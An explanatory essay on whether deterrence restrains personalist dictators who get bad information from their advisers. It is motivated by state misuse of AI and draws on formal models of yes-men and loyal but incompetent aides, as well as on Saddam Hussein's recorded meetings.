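# Misinformed dictators and the limits of deterrence

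## Deterrence, personalist rule and the argument about AI misuse

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening a cost greater than the gain. Most people know the idea from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and each counted on the other's leaders to understand that. The idea now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. A state could use AI to help build a biological weapon, or to mount a cyberattack on the systems that supply a country with power and water. One reassuring reply to the prospect of such catastrophic misuse is that rulers want to survive. An attack on that scale would invite retaliation that ended their rule and perhaps their lives, so even hostile rulers will refrain. (Similar reasoning underlies proposals for the leading AI powers to deter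 one another from dangerous projects.)

The reply depends on the ruler being able to tell which acts would destroy him. A dictator surrounded by frightened or flattering subordinates may misjudge this. It is an empirical question whether such misjudgments are large and common enough to undermine the argument, and people already disagree about this in the case of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2023), in *Why Is Vladimir Putin So Difficult to Deter?*, describes one camp that thinks the threat of massive retaliation will restrain the Russian president, and another that thinks he might use a nuclear weapon if he felt cornered or feared for his legacy. She leans towards the second camp, partly because rulers like Putin prize loyalty over competence in their advisers and hear mostly from people who agree with them.

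The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the pessimists some support. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) model a fully rational dictator who ends up with loyal but poor advisers. They note that most commentators who reasoned from rational self-interest were still discussing Putin's "bluff" on the eve of the war. This shows that predictions based on rational self-interest can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about whether threats of annihilation deter dictators, since no government had promised to destroy Russia if it invaded.

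Deterrence also differs from compellence, which uses threats to make someone do something, such as withdraw an army, give up a weapons programme or resign. Most of McDermott's examples of dictators resisting pressure are failed attempts at compellence. Sanctions did not get Putin to negotiate, and neither talks nor Donald Trump's threat of "fire and fury" stopped Kim Jong Un from building nuclear weapons. A ruler may expect to suffer at home if he reverses course in public, but holding back usually leaves his position unchanged. So the fact that Kim kept his weapons is poor evidence that he would use them.

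### Personalist, party and military dictatorships

The worry about misinformed rulers applies most to personalist regimes, dictatorships in which one person controls policy and appointments and no party, army or council can reliably check or remove him. The usual classification comes from Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and sorts them by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. In a dominant-party dictatorship, the ruling party controls them. In a military regime, the officers control them as a body, so the ruling general needs his colleagues' support. A general whom other officers cannot restrain counts as personalist, and the coders recorded, among other things, whether the dictator had had fellow officers killed or jailed.

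These differences should affect what the ruler is told. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) point out that senior people in party and military regimes have usually risen through the ranks, which gives them training and some standing of their own. A personalist ruler tends to pick friends and relatives and can dismiss them at will. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect personalist rulers to receive worse intelligence and to misread their adversaries' threats more often.

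Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that power concentrates in one leader by degrees, in many kinds of regime, and that fixed categories hide the change. In China, for example, the Communist Party still governs, but Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, describe both Xi Jinping and Putin as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks. They estimate that a few dozen autocracies are personalist today, though the number depends on the measure.

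### A rule for when a ruler attacks

Rational deterrence theory is the view that leaders compare expected costs and gains, so a credible and sufficient threat will restrain them. A bare version needs four quantities. G is the gain the ruler expects from attacking. L is what he would lose if the attack ruined him. The chance of ruin he perceives if he attacks is pA, and the chance he perceives if he refrains is pR. Attacking is then worth G − pA × L to him, and refraining is worth −pR × L. He attacks if the first expression is larger, which rearranges to:

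**G > (pA − pR) × L**

The difference pA − pR is the added risk of ruin. The rule simplifies a lot, since it assumes he enjoys the gain even if ruin follows and treats every kind of ruin as equally bad, but it shows where false beliefs cause harm.

L is the ruler's own loss, which may have little to do with his country's. Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), observed that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities. But losing office is very dangerous for this sort of ruler. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist dictators were immediately exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent of ousted leaders in dominant-party regimes. A large L gives a threat of ruin more weight, but it also makes a ruler more desperate if he comes to think that he will fall unless he acts.

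Suppose G = 10 and L = 100, in arbitrary units, with pA = 0.30 and pR = 0.05. Attacking adds 0.25 to the risk of ruin, an expected loss of 25, and the gain is only 10, so the threat deters him. If his aides persuade him that pA is 0.10, the added expected loss he sees falls to 5 and he attacks. He also attacks if he judges pA correctly but his aides convince him that enemies will probably strike even if he doesn't attack, which raises his estimate of pR to 0.25. The added expected loss he sees is again 5.

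| What the ruler believes | G | pA | pR | Added cost | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | Refrains |
| The gain is larger than it is | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | Attacks |
| Attacking is safer than it is | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | Attacks |
| Refraining is more dangerous than it is | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5 | Attacks |
| Retaliation is likelier than it is | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 45 | Refrains |
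| Three small errors at once | 11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 10 | Attacks |

### Four ways bad information can break deterrence

Aides may inflate the expected gain by promising a quick victory or overstating how well a weapon works. Blattman and colleagues mention the ruler who invades a neighbour with little idea of how hard it will resist. In the numerical example, this error alone would lead the ruler to attack only if he valued the prize at more than 25, two and a half times its real worth.

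A ruler who fully expects retaliation can still underrate the risk of acting. When Japan's leaders decided in 1941 to bomb Pearl Harbor, they took it for granted that this meant war with the United States. As Jervis recounts, though, many of them thought the Americans had too little at stake for an all-out effort and would settle after a limited war, leaving Japan in control of East Asia. When Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939, he foresaw that Britain and France would declare war, but thought they would lose interest once Poland had fallen. Both cases count as underrating pA because pA is the chance of ruin, and a limited war is not ruin. A dictator's faith in his own popularity can lead to the same mistake. American planners in the late 1970s wanted to threaten the Soviet party and security services because the regime needed them to rule. Jervis replied that Soviet leaders who believed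 their own propaganda might expect the party to re-form after being destroyed.

**An overrated risk from refraining.** Jervis thought governments that issue threats often overlook this error, because they picture an adversary tempted by gains when he is afraid of losses. In the autumn of 1950, Chinese leaders feared that the United States would threaten China once it had conquered North Korea. American leaders had no such intention and assumed that everyone could see that, but China entered the war. Stronger threats may not help against such a fear, because a threat that raises pA can also persuade the ruler that his enemies mean to destroy him whatever he does, which raises pR.

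**Some decisions never reach the ruler.** A commander may act without asking, or subordinates may hide a programme that the ruler would have stopped. The ruler's fear of ruin then restrains nobody, so the table has no row for this case. This also happens outside dictatorships. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorization. Jervis thinks this probably did some good by helping to convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue, but nobody in Washington had planned that effect.

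In the first three of these, the false belief may come from the ruler's subordinates or from the ruler himself, and the remedy depends on which. Jervis suspected that Japan's faith in a limited war was partly a motivated bias, meaning that its leaders read the evidence to fit what they needed to believe. Giving in to American demands seemed intolerable to them, and a short war was the only alternative they could bear to consider. Jervis separates motivated errors from innocent ones by asking whether the people who made them would have dropped them if someone had pointed them out, so an honest intelligence chief can correct the innocent ones.

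### Errors that strengthen deterrence, and how large an error it takes

Misinformation can also make a ruler more cautious. If the ruler in the example thinks his chance of ruin after attacking is 0.50, the added cost rises to 45 and he is further from attacking than the facts warrant. Jervis calls this self-deterrence. His main case is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders believed that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war. Working from a handful of raids in the First World War, they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They also failed to see that Germany had built its air force mainly to support its army. The exaggeration suited almost everyone. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars, advocates of appeasement wanted war to look unbearable, and their opponents wanted money for rearmament.

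So a frightened general who exaggerates the enemy's strength may help deter the ruler from attacking, but only if he exaggerates what the enemy would do *in response to an attack*. Paranoia about the enemy in general does not have the same effect. If it raises the ruler's pA from 0.30 to 0.50 and his pR from 0.05 to 0.25, the added cost is still 25.

How wrong the ruler has to be before he attacks depends on the gap between cost and gain. With L = 100, he attacks once he puts the added risk below 0.10, so he has to be wrong by more than 15 percentage points. If ruin is ten times worse, with L = 1,000, the true added cost is 250 and the gain is still 10. He then attacks only if he puts the added risk below 0.01, which means believing that the attack is almost free of danger. This supports the reassuring argument about AI, because a ruler would have to be more deluded to misuse it when the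 misuse is more catastrophic and the response more certain.

But errors can add up. In the last row of the table, the ruler overrates the gain by a tenth, underrates the risk of attacking by eight points and overrates the risk of refraining by seven. Together these errors lead him to attack, though none would do so alone. There is also reason to expect such errors to occur together. Jervis describes a general reluctance to see trade-offs, which leads people to believe that the policy they favour is better on every count, even when the counts are unrelated. Supporters of a ban on nuclear testing thought that tests were unhealthy, that they had little military value and that a ban would lead to further treaties. Opponents disagreed on all three. A ruler who wants to attack may likewise believe that attacking is profitable, safe and necessary, and his aides need only agree with him for these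 errors to persist.

### The dispute over rational deterrence theory

Political scientists argued for years about whether leaders reason in anything like this way. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989) defended rational deterrence theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. Their version already depends on perception, because a threat works if the would-be attacker's subjective expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by how likely he thinks it is) is lower for attacking than for leaving things alone. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, quotes their verdict that no other theoretical perspective had affected American foreign policy nearly as much as deterrence theory.

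Critics of deterrence theory had studied crises one at a time and found leaders who did not fit it. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, listed four assumptions that deterrence theorists generally make about a would-be attacker: that he reasons from means to ends, that he gambles for gains, that domestic politics does not constrain him, and that he knows whether he is the challenger or the defender. Such gamblers were uncommon in their cases, and some leaders calculated much as the theory requires and then did something else. Lebow and Stein dismissed the theories as about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". In one of their examples, from May 1967, the Egyptian minister of war estimated that Egypt's forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened on Israel's side. Israel routed those forces shortly afterward. Lebow and Stein asked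 whether the theory's defenders would set this estimate aside as pathology or count it as the kind of systematic miscalculation that defeats the theory.

Achen and Snidal had two answers to the case studies. The first was that crises are a biased sample, because when a threat works well enough, there is no crisis to study. The crises that do occur are also hard to classify. Achen and Snidal noted that scholars had classed the 1958 confrontation over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan just off the Chinese coast, as a success for deterrence, as a failure, and as too mild to include. Their second answer was that the theory holds even if leaders never calculate expected utilities, so long as they behave as if they did. The familiar comparison is with an athlete, who can hit a ball without doing the physics. Achen and Snidal disagreed with each other about whether statesmen ever make such calculations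 consciously.

Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence* (1989), did not think the comparison with athletes helped much. Athletes get thousands of attempts and see at once whether they missed, whereas statesmen face far more complicated situations, meet few of them, and seldom get clear feedback. He also pointed out that the theory does not supply a leader's values and beliefs, so researchers have to find them out separately. A scholar can therefore accept the rule's inequality completely and still not know what numbers a given dictator is putting into it. A ruler considering the first catastrophic use of AI would have no practice in choosing those numbers.

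## Models of why advisers mislead rulers

A dictator's idea of what would happen if he attacked comes largely from people whose jobs, and sometimes lives, depend on him. Economists and political scientists have built several models of what such people tell him. In most of these models everybody is rational. The ruler wants good information and understands why he isn't getting it, but he still ends up badly informed.

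### Yes-men

The simplest model, from Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), concerns firms whose managers have no objective measure of a worker's performance and must rely on their own judgement. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, sets out the argument as follows. A boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can produce a better estimate than the boss's, but only by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rough guess. This encourages effort, since a careful estimate will usually be closer to the boss's guess than a careless one. But an employee who has some idea of that guess can also earn more by moving his answer towards it.

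Suppose a ruler thinks a neighbouring country would collapse in ten days, and a staff officer who has studied the question thinks it would take sixty. An officer who knows the ruler's view might report twenty-five. This can happen without fear, and it could happen in a democracy or a software company. Prendergast finds that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers on a flat wage have no reason to shade their reports. The desire to conform also leads firms to centralize decisions.

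Yes-men amplify whatever the ruler already believes, so they can weaken or strengthen deterrence. They will confirm an overconfident ruler's hopes, but they will also confirm a ruler's belief that enemy bombers would flatten his capital, which makes him easier to deter. Conformity should also be worst on questions that nobody can check. Officials can eventually measure a harvest, but a ruler who never attacks never finds out what the retaliation would have been like. It would count against the theory if aides contradicted rulers as freely on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones, or if learning the ruler's opinion did not change what they reported.

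### The dictator's dilemma

Fear makes the problem worse. In 1998 Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare say anything that might displease him. He then knows less about what they really think and has more reason to feel insecure.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the public likes the ruler. A popular ruler always hears praise, but so does an unpopular one if people are scared enough. Let p be the chance that he is popular before anyone speaks, and f the chance that an unpopular ruler hears praise anyway. Once he has heard praise, the chance that he is popular is:

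**p / (p + (1 − p) × f)**

With p = 0.4 and little fear (f = 0.1), praise raises that chance to 0.87. With f = 0.5 it rises only to 0.57, and with f = 0.9 only to 0.43, so praise in a very repressive state is almost useless as evidence. The opposition can do the same calculation. In a mild regime, it believes the praise and leaves the ruler alone. In a very repressive one, the ruler doesn't believe the praise, and because he has a large security apparatus at hand, he deploys it whether or not there is a threat. Between these extremes, he may gamble that the praise is sincere while the opposition gambles that it isn't. Surprise overthrows should therefore happen mostly under moderate repression, and the most repressive rulers should be easily alarmed. Evidence that they are the most complacent would count against the model.

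Gehlbach and colleagues use Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania as their example of a lost gamble. In late 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled below a balcony in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when it jeered. Within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach and colleagues describe him as apparently oblivious of his unpopularity. That description fits the model badly, because the ruler in the model knows that praise from frightened people is weak evidence and discounts it.

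A rational ruler would discount what his generals say in the same way. If they would promise him an easy victory whatever the truth, he learns nothing from their promise and keeps the beliefs he had before he asked. So flattery can keep such a ruler ignorant without making him more confident. If a ruler is overconfident, he must either underestimate how much his aides flatter him or have been overconfident before he asked them.

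### Why a ruler might want a weaker aide

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why a ruler might not respond by hiring better people. An able vizier, or chief minister, is good at telling which plotters are likely to succeed, so he knows when to change sides. The ruler can threaten to punish treason, but he can carry out the threat only if he survives. This produces a loyalty–competence trade-off, in which able subordinates may betray the ruler, while weak ones are safer but advise him badly. The more vulnerable he is, the more he favours the weak ones. In a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model" and compared it to the model of the atom in a school physics lesson, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

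Their 2023 paper on degenerate autocracy contains a simpler version, which is easy to work through. In any period there is a probability q that the ruler is vulnerable, meaning that a challenger will overthrow him unless he takes strong and costly measures. He can't tell by himself, so he appoints an aide of competence θ, a number between 0 and 1. If the ruler is vulnerable, the aide always gets a warning. If the ruler is safe, the aide gets a false warning with probability 1 − θ. An aide who gets no warning knows that the ruler is safe and has nothing to gain by lying. After a warning, the aide's belief that the ruler really is vulnerable is:

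**ρ = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ))**

He can pass the warning on. The ruler then takes the costly measures, survives, and pays him a wage w. Or he can tell the ruler that all is well. If the warning was genuine, the ruler falls and the challenger gives the aide a reward R. If it was false, the ruler survives, finds out what the aide concealed, and inflicts a punishment π. Lying is worth ρR − (1 − ρ)π on average, so the aide betrays the ruler if:

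**R > (w + (1 − ρ)π) / ρ**

In an example where the prior chance of a real threat is q = 0.2, loyalty is worth w = 1 to an aide, and the punishment for failed treason is π = 2, an aide with competence θ = 0.9 who gets a warning is 71 percent sure that it is genuine. He will betray the ruler for any reward above 2.2. An aide with θ = 0.3 gets so many false warnings that he is only 26 percent sure. Because he risks punishment if he is wrong, a challenger has to offer him more than 9.4. The less competent aide is safer for the ruler because he can't be confident that treason will work.

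The ruler doesn't know what the challenger is offering, only how likely different offers are. Suppose, for example, that offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, so smaller offers are more likely than larger ones.

| | Able aide (θ = 0.9) | Dull aide (θ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aide's confidence in a warning | 71% | 26% |
| Reward needed to buy him | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| Chance he lies after a warning | 58% | 10% |
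| Chance the ruler falls | 12% | 2% |
| Chance the ruler takes costly measures | 12% | 69% |

With the dull aide, the ruler is much less likely to fall but takes emergency measures most of the time, usually unnecessarily. Given these numbers, he prefers the dull aide if he values keeping power more than about six times as much as avoiding the measures.

The dull aide is honest but has poor judgement, and his mistakes are false alarms. Egorov and Sonin write that less competent subordinates raise the chance of a fatal policy mistake, but under their own formulas a duller aide makes the ruler less likely to lose power and more likely to take measures he didn't need. In terms of the rule for when a ruler attacks, constant false alarms make him overrate the danger of doing nothing. That could lead him to attack if he thinks an attack would remove the danger. It does not explain why he would expect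 the attack to be easy, so the model is at best a partial explanation of the invasion of Ukraine.

### How repression raises the stakes

Egorov and Sonin then let the game repeat. Whoever wins a power struggle decides whether to repress the loser, which in their model can mean killing him. Repression helps in the short run because a new challenger may not appear in the next period. But it also gives the winner a reputation for repression, so if he later falls, his successor will expect him to take revenge if he returns to power and will not dare to spare him. Because the ruler now has more to lose from being overthrown, he is more inclined to choose less able but safer aides.

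Autocracies can avoid this decline. If leaders expect their rivals to show mercy, they can risk showing it too, and they can survive losing power. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But when everyone expects repression, a leader represses too, because he gains nothing by sparing rivals who would not spare him. In *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), an article in his business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, Egorov argued that regular changes of leader reset this process. He gave China before Xi Jinping as an example and saw no reason to think that Xi's second decade would escape the decline.

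So the quality of a ruler's aides should fall after he has jailed or killed rivals, and fall further where repression works well. Rulers who can expect a quiet retirement should keep more competent aides. Evidence that purges had no effect on whom rulers appoint would refute this. Egorov and Sonin concede that Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, brought in competent economic reformers in 1957–59, nearly two decades into his rule. They regard him as an exception to a pattern that holds on average.

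Their list of disasters is less persuasive. It includes Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Japan's war on the United States and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. They picked these cases because they ended badly, so we can learn little from them about how often misinformed rulers blunder. Some of the regimes weren't even personalist. General Galtieri of Argentina, for example, headed a military junta.

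*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) explains the same trade-off differently, by emphasizing what happens to an aide after the ruler falls. An incapable aide tries harder to keep the ruler in power because, unlike a capable one, he can't hope to work for the next government. In this model, a capable aide is a risk even if he is no better than anyone else at telling which plots will succeed.

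Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model in which the aide himself might seize power. An incompetent ruler has no stable right-hand man, because he would have to share too much to keep one loyal. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, often acted as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler such as Kemal Atatürk of Turkey can have a very able deputy, though Gehlbach calls such partnerships exceptional. The model matters for deterrence because, if it is right that weak rulers get weak advisers and strong rulers can get strong ones, a dictator's own ability is a rough guide to how well informed he is. In Egorov and Sonin's account, by contrast, even a brilliant ruler ends up with mediocre advisers once he has killed enough people.

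### Lies that build up over a long reign

A ruler can also become badly informed without choosing bad advisers. In Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a mathematician treats dictatorship as a faulty control system. The ruler has a plan, such as a target for steel production, and corrects course according to what his advisers report. In the basic version:

**dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW**

**de = −k g(e, v) dt**

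Here v is how far the country is from the plan, with a shortfall counted as negative, and e is the distortion in the reports. The ruler sees only v − e. Random events such as bad weather are represented by σ dW, while α sets how quickly the ruler's orders take effect and k sets how quickly the reports become distorted. The function g grows with the country's difficulties and is never negative, so the distortion never decreases. Putkaradze argues that an adviser who suddenly became honest would have to explain why things had apparently worsened overnight, and might lose his job or suffer a harsher punishment.

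Suppose production is 10 below target and the adviser admits to 2. The ruler orders a correction big enough only for 2. The real shortfall persists, the adviser has more to hide next time, and eventually the ruler sees a small surplus where there is a large shortfall and eases off. In Putkaradze's simulations, a new ruler with honest advisers cuts the gap between plan and reality roughly tenfold in about a year. Then the gap grows again, and after about twelve years it is several times its original size. Early in this decline, the ruler sees a gap only about a tenth as large as the real one, and it grows much more slowly.

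Adding more advisers doesn't help. Putkaradze modeled a ruler who averages the reports of ten advisers, but they all distort the truth in the same direction, so the average is distorted too. When the advisers could talk to one another, they formed clusters of opinion, and the same decline occurred.

Much of this follows from the assumption that lies never shrink. When Putkaradze relaxed that assumption and let a shrewd adviser quietly reduce his lies while the real gap was small, some simulated regimes stayed stable for forty years, although several shocks close together could still destabilize them. The speed of the decline is also a guess, not based on measurements of how fast officials start lying. Putkaradze chose k so that errors would grow a hundredfold in eight years, reasoning that democracies usually change leaders after eight to ten.

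The one comparison with data uses Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. Putkaradze took the official figures as the plan and Western estimates as the truth, and fitted the model to the difference. This is a weak test because he tuned three quantities to a short series, and many steadily growing curves would have fitted it. Officials also published their figures as propaganda, so the figures don't show what Stalin privately believed.

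Both this model and Egorov and Sonin's predict that rulers will be worse informed late in their reigns, but they differ on whether replacing advisers helps. If accumulated lies are the cause, as in this model, replacing an old adviser with a newcomer should help, since the newcomer has no lies to protect and can blame his predecessor. If the cause is the ruler's preference for loyal advisers over competent ones, as in Egorov and Sonin's model, replacing advisers will usually make things worse.

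### McDermott's account of the ruler himself

In the yes-men, dilemma and vizier models, the ruler reasons well with the information he has. McDermott doubts that he does. Her 2023 article gives three reasons to think personalist leaders are dangerous: few institutions constrain them, their personalities go unchecked (she stresses narcissism), and they learn poorly from mistakes.

Weak constraints affect how a leader thinks as well as what he can do. A prime minister who has to persuade a cabinet works through the argument for a policy, and may notice that the policy is bad. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that personalist leaders can skip this step, so they rely more on fast, emotional judgement. They have also survived long enough to trust their instincts over abstract data.

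A narcissistic leader considers what is best for himself and ignores the consequences for his country, and out of arrogance he may not believe that the other side could retaliate. This kind of misperception undermines deterrence, and it can arise without flattery from advisers. McDermott also asks whether retaliation would deter a narcissist with a painful terminal illness. Such a leader might attack without being misinformed, because he would have little left to lose.

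She agrees with Jervis that leaders face too few crises to learn much from them, and adds that in a dictatorship nobody dares to point out errors. Her slides in NSI's *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas* list other obstacles to learning, including groupthink, hoarding of information and a belief that failure is unacceptable.

The psychological research behind this provides strong evidence that overconfidence is very common, but weaker evidence that dictators are worse than other leaders. McDermott's own example of overconfidence about a new technology is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose crashes killed more than sixty people. Democratic leaders also get no more practice at nuclear crises than dictators do. McDermott's case rests on the claim that democracies correct their leaders' errors and personalist regimes don't, which is plausible but needs evidence from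 real decisions.

She expects the problem to be worse with emerging technologies, including AI, because a ruler who appoints loyalists may have no adviser who understands the risks or whom he will listen to. But poor advice can also limit what he can build. Her slides cite a "personalist paradox" from the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan, in which personalist rulers are more likely to want nuclear weapons and to start programmes, but less likely to succeed because their weak bureaucracies struggle to run large industrial projects.

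McDermott and the formal theorists disagree about how a ruler would respond to accurate information that he had reason to trust. The theorists' rational ruler with poor sources would change his mind, while McDermott's narcissist might dismiss the information or punish the person who brought it. Records of how rulers responded to bad news are therefore the best evidence for choosing between these accounts. A dictator who regularly changed course after hearing it would count against McDermott's.

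### What rulers can do about it

Rulers know that their aides deceive them, and one response is to have two agencies report separately on the same question. Neither can safely lie unless it expects the other to tell the same lie. Egorov and Sonin noted that the members of a council of advisers would have to coordinate a betrayal, although the abler ones would still be more tempted. But rival agencies protect a ruler from disloyalty better than from conformity. If both know what he hopes to hear, they will both lean towards it, and he may take their agreement as confirmation.

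Informers can tell a ruler who is plotting, but Wintrobe's original point was that they also make everyone else more careful about what they say, so the ruler learns less about what ordinary people think. A freer press would tell him more, and Putkaradze cites research showing that autocrats without rich natural resources tend to allow one because they need better government. Egorov and Sonin observe that relying on someone else for information amounts to sharing power with that person, so the rulers who most need an independent press often feel least able to risk it.

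Gehlbach and colleagues suggest managed elections, which a ruler rigs enough that he sometimes wins even when he is unpopular, but not so much that winning is no evidence of support. These elections work mainly by convincing the opposition that he has real support. He may learn from a defeat that he is unpopular, but by then it may be too late to call out the security forces.

### From plots at home to retaliation from abroad

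Most of these remedies, like most of the models, concern what a ruler knows about his own country. McDermott argues that personalist leaders often worry more about a coup than about a foreign strike. Such a ruler chooses his intelligence chief for loyalty, but relies on the same man to predict how Washington or Beijing would react to an attack. The loyalty–competence trade-off could therefore damage foreign intelligence even though it arises from domestic threats.

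Models of deliberate betrayal apply less well to deterrence. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the aide lies because a challenger will reward him once the ruler is gone. If retaliation would kill the aide along with the ruler, he can't collect that reward. He has a motive to encourage an attack that would prove fatal to the ruler only if he expects to survive the retaliation himself, for instance because the foreign power wants to remove the ruler and would deal with his lieutenants afterwards. So the more devastating the threatened response, the less reason an aide has to lead the ruler into it on purpose.

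An aide who would die with the regime may still keep quiet. Suppose he knows that an attack would add 25 percentage points to the chance of ruin, as in the earlier numerical example. If objecting has a one in twenty chance of changing the ruler's mind, it improves his chance of survival by 1.25 points, so he is safer saying nothing if he thinks the ruler kills more than one objector in eighty. If retaliation were certain to destroy the regime, he would be safer objecting unless he thought the ruler killed more than one objector in twenty. Certain retaliation gives the aide more reason to object, but that may not be enough under a ruler like Stalin or Saddam Hussein.

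Plotters also hide from the ruler, whereas a foreign government that wants to deter him wants him to hear its threat and can make it on television. He doesn't need an honest aide to learn of it. But he does need advice on whether the government would carry out the threat and whether his own forces could withstand the response. Nobody can check this advice until after he attacks, so his aides can tell him what he wants to hear with little risk of being caught beforehand.

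## Saddam Hussein's records: bad information and the wars of 1990 and 2003

Outsiders rarely learn what a dictator's advisers told him, which makes models of such advice hard to test. Only eleven minutes of recordings of Hitler's private conversation survive, for example. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the main exception. Saddam became president in 1979, invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and ruled until an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003. He taped many of his meetings with ministers and generals, and American troops captured thousands of hours of these recordings, along with tens of millions of pages of documents.

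### What the tapes can and cannot show

The best introduction to the tapes is *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (2010), which Woods, Palkki and colleagues prepared at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the US government. The editors worked from written summaries of more than 2,300 hours of Saddam's conversations. They picked out about 900 tapes on national security and printed selections from 87 recordings.

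A tape preserves what someone told Saddam on a particular day, who spoke first and how he reacted. Memoirs are less reliable on such points, because the survivors of a lost war tend to remember having had doubts. The people in the room probably assumed that Saddam was recording them, since eavesdropping was normal in Baghdad, but they didn't expect foreigners to listen. A tape can't preserve what somebody was too frightened to say. The editors identified people mainly by their voices, so a minister who said nothing in a meeting left no trace.

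The surviving records have large gaps. Soldiers found some files still on shelves, some in heaps awaiting destruction and some in bags buried in a garden. The regime had tried to destroy its files on weapons of mass destruction and on ethnic cleansing in the Kurdish north. Saddam also seems to have discussed some of the most sensitive subjects with one adviser at a time, without recording the conversations. Most of the tapes date from 1983 to 1996. Very few come from 2002 and 2003, by which time Saddam suspected UN weapons inspectors of bugging his palaces and preferred to meet people outdoors. For the months before his fall, historians depend mainly on documents and on what Iraqi officers told American interviewers afterwards.

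The documents also have limits as evidence. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008), an earlier study of the 1991 war from the Iraqi side, warns that officials had reasons to file carefully documented falsehoods, and that translation can lose the allusions in Saddam's Arabic. Dates can be wrong too. The archive dates one important discussion of American intentions to 11 October 1990, but the speakers mention an announcement that US defense secretary Dick Cheney made two weeks later. The survey's editors also admit that others would have chosen different excerpts. The 87 selections can show that Saddam's aides lied to him, and sometimes why, but they cannot establish how often.

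### How bad news reached Saddam

On 7 July 1984, in the fourth year of the war with Iran, Saddam complained to a group of air force officers about the reports he was getting. He told them that "the truth, even the painful one" satisfied him, but that when he ordered an investigation, the investigators felt they had to find something because the order came from him. Even members of his General Command had kept setbacks from him for hours.

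To check his commanders' reports, Saddam questioned ordinary soldiers himself after battles, with their division and corps commanders sitting beside them. He explained that he trusted his commanders but could draw conclusions from a soldier's own words that he could not draw from a commander's written report. The rational ruler in the formal models would do the same. The check was imperfect because a private soldier had good reason to be careful about what he said to the president in front of his general.

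Saddam was also easy to mislead on technical matters. In a conversation in late 1983 or early 1984, he mentioned that he had agreed to buy 2,700 tanks from China. One of the men with him said that the upgraded model was in the same class as the American M60s that Iran had bought. Woods and colleagues comment that Saddam's advisers were grossly misinforming him about the quality of various tanks and that he didn't appear to know the difference. The yes-man model requires only that an adviser know what the leader hopes to hear, and this speaker knew because he knew what Saddam had bought.

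The frankest admission came from Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his military industries, in the spring of 1991. An American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, and uprisings had followed in the Shia south and the Kurdish north. Kamil told Saddam that his circle had hidden the true state of the army from him. He said morale in Kuwait had sunk as low as it could go and nobody had dared to report it. When Saddam asked whether they had been afraid or shy, Kamil said both. He added that the governor of Samawah, a southern city, had confessed to him that he had lied to the leadership, because a man who didn't talk like the others would look as if he had achieved nothing and might lose his post.

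Saddam replied that Kamil had complained about the army's morale early on. He said he had been surprised to find that nobody else felt that way, and had wondered whether Kamil had been careless with his information. So at least one accurate report had reached Saddam, and he seems to have discounted it because everybody else kept quiet. Moments later he praised the commanders he had telephoned during the worst of the fighting. The most pessimistic thing they ever told him was that matters would improve, God willing, and he took this as proof of excellent morale.

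Saddam could nevertheless accept bad news and act on it. On 3 April 1991 he told his commanders that the army had collapsed partly because it was too big. When he occupied Kuwait, he had created new divisions for political effect, although they lacked equipment and training. He now wanted fifteen good divisions instead of forty-five. This is some evidence against the view that a personalist ruler simply punishes or ignores anyone who brings him unwelcome facts.

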